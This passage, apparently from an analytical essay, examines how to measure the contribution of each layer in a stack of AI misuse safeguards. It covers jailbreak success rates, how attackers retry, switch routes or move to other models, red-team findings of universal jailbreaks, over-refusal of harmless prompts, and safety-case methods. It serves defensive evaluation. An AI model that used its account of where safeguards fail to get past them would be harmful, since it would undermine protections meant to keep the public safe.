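To find which safeguards failed on the same inputs, the researchers tested all seven on the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on Vicuna's own answers. Their correlation therefore doesn't show that they detect the same things. Four of the seven safeguards passed on Vicuna's answers for almost every prompt, while the guard blocked 786 of the 800. Calculating correlations without a no-safeguard comparison would have made inactive safeguards look like overlapping ones.

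The opposite mistake is possible with Llama-2, where the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but its results almost matched those of the model with no safeguard (phi of 0.965). Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A company that divided credit by counting blocks in its logs would credit the probe with stopping 64% of the attacks, although removing it would have changed very little. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded.

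### The assembled stack

Because the guard accounted for so much of the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards on Vicuna. Attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time against this stack, compared with 64.7% against the best of the six alone, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points.

The researchers compared this with a prediction from the separate tests, the 47.3% of requests on which attackers had beaten all six safeguards one at a time. Multiplying the six success rates would have given an even lower prediction of about 14%, but that counts Vicuna's own refusals six times, once in each rate. Counting the refusals only once gives about 64%, which is above the measured rate.

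Much of the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% probably comes from luck in the separate runs, though Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between the safeguards. By the identity, two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a phi of 0.62, will both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict a 67% success rate against a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, although attackers would still succeed 74% of the time. The two probes were nearly such a stack, since neither blocked any of the successful attack prompts. Their predicted rate was 67%, and the measured rate was 75%.

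An attacker who fails against one layer in a test because of bad luck may succeed against the whole stack on another try. Developers who combine separate test results request by request will then overestimate the stack's safety. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

If we treat the other six safeguards as one layer, the Vicuna results cover all four configurations, which is rare for a real stack.

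| Guard model | Other six safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 74% |
| On | Off | 3% |
| Off | On | 57.3% |
| On | On | 2.3% |

The full stack lowers the success rate by 71.7 percentage points. If the guard comes first, it gets credit for 71 of these points and the other six safeguards together get 0.7. If it comes last, it gets 55 and the other six get 16.7. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 63 for the guard and 8.7 for the other six combined. The guard and the other six overlap by 16 points, the difference between the guard's credit when it comes first and when it comes last.

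On a logarithmic scale, the overlap almost disappears. The guard divides the attack success rate by about 25 whether or not the other safeguards are on, and the others divide it by about 1.3 whether or not the guard is on. Independent safeguards would produce this pattern, but the two lowest rates come from only nine and seven successful attacks, so the close match may be luck. Vicuna's safety training was on throughout, so these figures don't measure its contribution.

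The results for harmless prompts are better evidence of interaction. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Luck in the attacks can't explain this, because the prompts were fixed and the gap was the same in all three runs. On a separate sample of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 99.5%, against a predicted 90%.

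Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator, which both change what the model generates and together can cause refusals that neither causes alone. A developer comparing a layer's benefit with the trouble it causes users must also divide these refusals between the layers. The 23 extra refusals are a joint effect, so the developer can't use the safeguards' separate refusal rates to determine which layer is responsible.

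Any per-layer figure from such a stack therefore depends on the other layers, the attack and the model being protected. The same guard's reduction could be 71, 55 or 3 points at the same settings. The perturbation aggregator lowered attack success on Vicuna but not on Llama-2 when both faced fixed sets of prompts. If a developer publishes a layer's share without these details, readers can't tell whether it applies to their own product.

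The exact numbers probably don't carry over to current commercial stacks. Both models date from 2023, most of the safeguards barely worked, and the tests covered only single-prompt attacks. Stronger safeguards would also be harder to study this way, because phi is undefined for a layer that never misses, and when attacks almost never succeed, a few chance successes can change phi completely. On Llama-2, where only about 15% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, the three estimates of the control were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171.

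### Combining a probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found a pair of dissimilar detectors that complement each other better than a pair of similar ones. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that Claude has already produced, and compared it with two classifiers that are separate language models. The larger classifier came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about a third of its size.

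The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, so none could score better just by blocking more. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, and it added negligible computation.

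Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's gave a substantially lower attack success rate than either had alone. Averaging the smaller and larger classifiers' scores took more compute but brought only a modest improvement. The larger classifier's scores were also less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. All three were trained on similar data, so the probe probably gained something from reading Claude's internal states instead of the text.

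Lower correlation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probe was also a better detector than the smaller classifier. However, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found, in tests of safeguards on AI agents' actions, that a layer's accuracy alone did not predict what it added to a stack.

The identity at the start of this section can't be used to calculate each detector's credit from Anthropic's result, because the researchers measured how similarly the detectors ranked exchanges, not how often both missed the same attack. Averaging scores also differs from letting either detector block an exchange. An exchange that looks moderately suspicious to both might be blocked on its average score, even if neither would have blocked it alone. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, which could have exaggerated the gain, but they found that equal weights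 worked nearly as well.

In another version of the combination, the probe checks every exchange and calls the larger classifier only when it finds something suspicious. On the test data, this stopped more attacks than running the larger classifier on every exchange, at about a hundredth of the computing cost. The order of the layers affects the cost because the probe determines how often the larger classifier runs.

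Anthropic then built a full system on this design to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They had found five in about 569,000 attempts against an earlier system that used two classifiers and no probe.

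Those results work out to 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts for the new system and 0.009 for the earlier one. This nearly twofold difference could be due to chance, because if both systems had the earlier system's rate, testers would find one vulnerability or none in the new system about 48% of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models. The test on 7,000 fixed exchanges is therefore better evidence that the probe added protection, although the attackers in those exchanges could not adapt to it.

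## When the risk of a partial stack has no single value

Outside a test with fixed prompts, attackers change what they do when a safeguard stops them, so R(S) depends on who they are, how hard they try and how much time they have had, as well as on the configuration. Every method of dividing credit so far, however, assumes that R(S) is a single number for each configuration.

### Two routes to the same harm

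Suppose attackers can get dangerous help from a model only by jailbreaking the public version or by getting hold of an account with special permissions. Classifiers (C) close the first route completely, and access controls (A) close the second. With neither layer in place, 100 attackers succeed, 50 by each route.

If attackers never switch routes, each layer stops its own 50 and the effects add. If every attacker who finds one route closed switches to the other, neither layer stops anyone alone, but together they stop all 100.

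| | Attackers never switch | Attackers always switch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with only one layer on | 50 | 100 |
| Risk with both layers on | 0 | 0 |
| First-in figure of each layer | 50 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out figure of each layer | 50 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each layer | 50 | 50 |

The layers are identical in both columns, and only the attackers differ. A laboratory test of the classifiers could not show which column applies.

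The Shapley value doesn't show how many blocked attackers switch. If a fraction s of them switch, each layer's first-in figure is 50(1 − s) and its leave-one-out figure is 50(1 + s), so their average, the Shapley value, is always 50. A reader who sees only the two Shapley values can't tell whether dropping a layer would let in half of the attackers or all of them.

The share who switch probably grows with time, because people need a while to find the other route and tell each other about it. A company that measured the classifiers might get a figure near 50 in the week after launch and near zero a year later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. OpenAI cut the success rate of one universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 to 0%, but the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in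 every round of its own testing, often within hours. The institute's testers could see details of the safeguards that real attackers can't, but they still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks after OpenAI had dealt with the ones they reported.

### Attackers who keep trying

Effort can change the figures even when there is only one route. Suppose the independent three-layer stack faces 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts instead of one. Each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, and one success is enough to do a unit of harm. The full stack lets through 4% of attempts, so an attacker fails all 20 times with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

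| | One attempt each | Twenty attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the full stack | 96 | 44 |
| First-in figures (T, C, A) | 60, 80, 50 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Leave-one-out figures | 6, 16, 4 | 32, 43, 25 |
| Shapley values | 29, 44, 23 | 14, 20, 10 |

The layers overlap heavily against people who try once, but any single layer is nearly useless against people who try 20 times. In that second case, the leave-one-out figures add up to more than twice the risk that the whole stack removes. Access controls look dispensable in the first column, but dropping them would lose more than half of the protection in the second.

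An attacker's skill matters as well as persistence. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models with combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. Against the two weaker models, about 2% and 6% of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 46% and 77% of 500 combinations that an experienced tester built from the same techniques.

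### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker blocked by one company's model can also "shop around" for another, as Timm and colleagues warn. They found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

Suppose the three-layer stack stops 96 attackers, and 70 of them then get the same help from a competitor. The risk from the developer's product has fallen by 96 units, but the risk to the world has fallen by only 26. The two measures can also rank layers differently. If classifiers mostly block help that is freely available from other models, while access controls restrict an ability that no other model has, the classifiers could reduce the risk from the product more than the access controls do, but reduce the risk to the world less.

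An attacker who moves to another model doesn't always get the same help. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that a commercial model can still be useful to someone who has an equally capable unsafe one, for example because the commercial model runs faster or has better supporting software. The two models may also be good at different things. Some of the 70 displaced attackers might therefore fail or take longer.

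Two companies with similar models are like the two layers in the first example. If only one adds safeguards, determined attackers use the other company's model, and the first company's safeguards seem to have achieved nothing. A regulator that could require safeguards from both would need to know how much they reduce risk together. A company reporting to its own board might reasonably use the risk reduction for its own product, as long as it doesn't describe that figure as harm prevented in the world.

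### A model without safety training

A company can switch off a classifier without changing the rest of the system. But safety training changes the model itself, so "training off" has to mean some other model, and there are at least three candidates. One is a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Another is a helpful-only model, like the one in Anthropic's tests. A third is a model trained with the company's earlier safety training method.

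Suppose that without other safeguards, the helpful-only model allows 100 units of harm, the earlier recipe allows 50, and the base model allows 30 because it is clumsy to use. The current training allows 40, as before, and classifiers and access controls have the same pass rates with every model. The last three columns give Shapley values.

| "Training off" means | Removed by the stack | Training | Classifiers | Access controls |
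|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 96 | 29 | 44 | 23 |
| Earlier recipe | 46 | 4.8 | 27.3 | 13.8 |
| Base model | 26 | −4.8 | 20.7 | 10.2 |

Training gets a negative share in the last row because the finished model is more useful than the base model, including to attackers. The choice of baseline also affects the credit for classifiers and access controls, even though those layers stay the same.

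The helpful-only model suits a company measuring the total effect of its safety training, while the earlier recipe suits one deciding whether the latest improvements were worth the resources spent on them. The base model is hardest to defend because the comparison combines the effects of safety training with those of the training that makes the product useful.

Even with a fixed baseline, the result depends on the test. On OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher for safe responses than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm, Sol refused 10.3% and Astra 98.2%, a gain of almost 88 points. OpenAI had instructed attacker models to write those prompts to beat earlier models, so it expected Sol to score badly. Astra is also more capable, so some of the difference may not come from the safety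 recipe.

Changing the training can require changes to other layers too. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because the patterns they detect differ between models. To test classifiers around a model without safety training, it would probably have to build new ones. The classifiers in that row of the table would then differ from those in the full stack.

### Layers that change one another's rules

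Some safeguards are hard to define without others. OpenAI's account enforcement relies on its monitors, so enforcement without monitoring could mean either that nobody gets banned, as in the earlier example with classifiers and account bans, or that the company finds suspects some other way, such as through tips from outsiders. The second option is a different safeguard with a different effect.

Trusted access is more awkward because it loosens the blocks for some people. Astra completed 76.9% of the tasks in a test of simulated attacks with Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders, compared with 7.4% under the default safeguards. Monitoring stays on, and OpenAI still blocks the most dangerous categories of help.

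Suppose strict blocks let through 10% of misuse attempts and looser blocks let through 60%. Of 100 attempts, 2 come from accounts with trusted access, perhaps because someone has stolen a defender's password. If trusted accounts get the looser blocks and everyone else gets the strict ones, the residual risk is 98 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 11 successful attempts. If removing the tiers means giving everyone the strict blocks, the risk falls to 10, so trusted access adds one successful attempt. If it means giving everyone the looser blocks, the risk rises to 60, so trusted access prevents 49. Both calculations are correct, so a company has to decide which blocks it would adopt if it removed the tiers.

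Astra's refusals also depend on information from outside the model. OpenAI trained it with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard one allows, and applies it to accounts assessed as higher risk. Without the systems that assess accounts, the model would apply the standard boundary to everyone. The extra refusals require both the training and the assessment, so testing the model alone with its standard settings would miss them.

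A company can avoid some of these problems by treating dependent safeguards as one layer, or by testing only combinations it could run. If a safeguard has several settings, the company can replace "on" and "off" with the settings it is choosing between. Each remedy makes the table of risks meaningful again but leaves some of the original questions about single layers unanswered.

### When no attack succeeds

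A strong stack may show no failures at all in testing. The rule used earlier for Anthropic's contractors then limits how high the true failure rate p could be. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the 95% bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%.

Suppose about 40% of attacks succeed without safeguards, and none of 1,000 succeed with training alone, with classifiers alone or with both. The first-in figures are then close to 40 percentage points, and the Shapley values are about 20 each. But a developer deciding whether to drop a layer needs its leave-one-out figure, which this test can't determine precisely. If adding training never raises the risk, its leave-one-out figure could be anything from zero to about 0.3 points. For a service that faces a million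 such attempts a year, dropping training could therefore allow anywhere from no extra successful attacks to about 3,000.

More trials help slowly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours a low failure rate over a higher one. If the higher rate is p and the lower one is r × p, the number of trials needed to make a clean result τ times as likely under the higher rate is roughly

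n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

Suppose we want to know whether a layer halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Seeing no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is weak evidence about whether the layer helped. It would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure for that result to be only a tenth as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

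Using better attackers can be more efficient than running more prompts. In one of Kaur's invented cases, a testing team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that team fails to break a system, that one campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the failure rates above. A team that breaks nearly every system, safe or unsafe, provides much less evidence when it fails.

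Timm and colleagues could report only a lower bound for the two stronger models in their tests. None of the 1,500 combinations they tried was a universal jailbreak for either model, so they estimated that finding one, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The models share this bound because they passed the same tests, but their security could still differ greatly. The tests also left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which the researchers expect to work better on well-protected systems.

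Some published results of zero don't include enough information to put even an upper bound on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a 0% reported without the number of trials or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. OpenAI reports that four outside organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its severity criteria, but its description of their work doesn't give the number of attempts. Even that number would need careful interpretation, because attempts aren't independent when a tester learns from each failed one.

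### Stating the conditions

One reply to these problems is that R(S) becomes a definite number once someone specifies the conditions. Kaur makes this point about failure rates in general, which depend on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as the model. For a stack, the company also has to specify the time period, what replaces a missing layer, and whether harm done through other companies' models counts.

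A usable claim might be that removing the classifiers would raise the risk by 16 units for novices who make one attempt each, with safety training and access controls still in place. This is longer than "classifiers contribute 16", but other people can test it and check whether it applies to their own case.

Credit can also be calculated when the attackers' behavior is uncertain. If 70% of attackers never switch routes and 30% always do, each layer in the two-route example has a first-in figure of 35 and a leave-one-out figure of 65. Shapley values can be averaged with the same weights because they satisfy the additivity axiom. A company could therefore publish one table for each kind of attacker and let readers apply their own weights.

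The weights may be little more than guesses, however, and a company could choose the attacker that makes its favourite layer look best. Testers also have to let attackers adapt afresh to each configuration. If they design attacks against the full stack and replay them with one layer removed, they may miss an easier attack that the layer had been stopping, which would make that layer's leave-one-out figure too low. Predicting a stack's performance from separate tests can also mislead, since the six safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled let through more attacks than such a prediction implied.

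### Judging the stack as a whole

A developer can instead ask only whether the complete stack makes the model safe enough. The developer can argue that it does with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could argue that an AI assistant with safeguards doesn't raise expected harm above a chosen threshold.

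The developer first defines the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in a particular way. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get answers to the requests. Each member's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

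The developer tests account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the red team. The developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates that penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. Combining the results gives E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

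An "uplift model" then converts time into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long attackers are willing to keep going, and the chance of success after a given time. They estimate that chance both for a world without the assistant and for a helpful-only version of it. If an attacker makes Q requests per day, the safeguards delay progress according to

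p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_helpful-only(r/Q).

An attacker who needs 20 days with the helpful-only assistant, plus 40 days to evade the safeguards, has the same chance of success after 60 days as an attacker who faces no safeguards has after 20. In each case, the risk is a × D × the average chance of success over the times that attackers are willing to spend.

As an invented example, suppose there are 50 attempts a year, and 80% of attackers give up after 60 days and the rest after 180. Suppose also that evading the safeguards always takes twice as long as the other work.

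| | Success by 60 days | Success by 180 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 6% | 1.0 |
| Helpful-only assistant | 10% | 30% | 7.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 1.8 |

The safeguards remove 5.2 expected successes a year, which is v(S) for the full stack with a helpful-only baseline. But the safety case depends on the uplift, which is the difference in expected successes between the safeguarded assistant and no assistant. The uplift is 0.8, so the assistant passes if the developer's threshold is 1.

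The argument also allows for attackers who adapt after launch. The red team keeps working, using any jailbreaks that circulate online, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough. The full safety case also requires that no other route to harm matters and that the safeguards will stay in place.

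Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose values that err on the side of caution. The model assumes, for example, that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. The method also suits slow projects better than attacks that need only a few answers, since a month would be too long to respond to such attacks.

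A developer choosing between layers can use the safety case to look for the cheapest stack that keeps risk below the threshold, rather than asking how much each layer contributes. Each candidate stack needs its own evaluation, with a red team free to adapt to it. Bans are a partial exception because the developer has already measured separately how much they delay attackers. Suppose bans account for half of the evasion time in the example, and the helpful-only assistant gives a 4% chance of success after 30 days and 16% after 90. Without bans, attackers would reach those chances after 60 and 180 days. Expected successes would rise from 1.8 to 3.2 a year and the uplift from 0.8 to 2.2, so the stack would fail. This estimate is rough because red-team members who know that bans will delay them may attack more cautiously than people who face no bans.

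A cautious upper bound on risk can show that a stack is below a threshold, but the difference between two such bounds can be larger or smaller than a layer's true effect. If the developer's bound is 1.8 successes a year with a layer and 2.5 without it, the true figures might be 0.5 and 2.4, or 1.7 and 1.7. Even if both stacks are below the threshold, the developer would not know how much protection it gave up by choosing the cheaper one.
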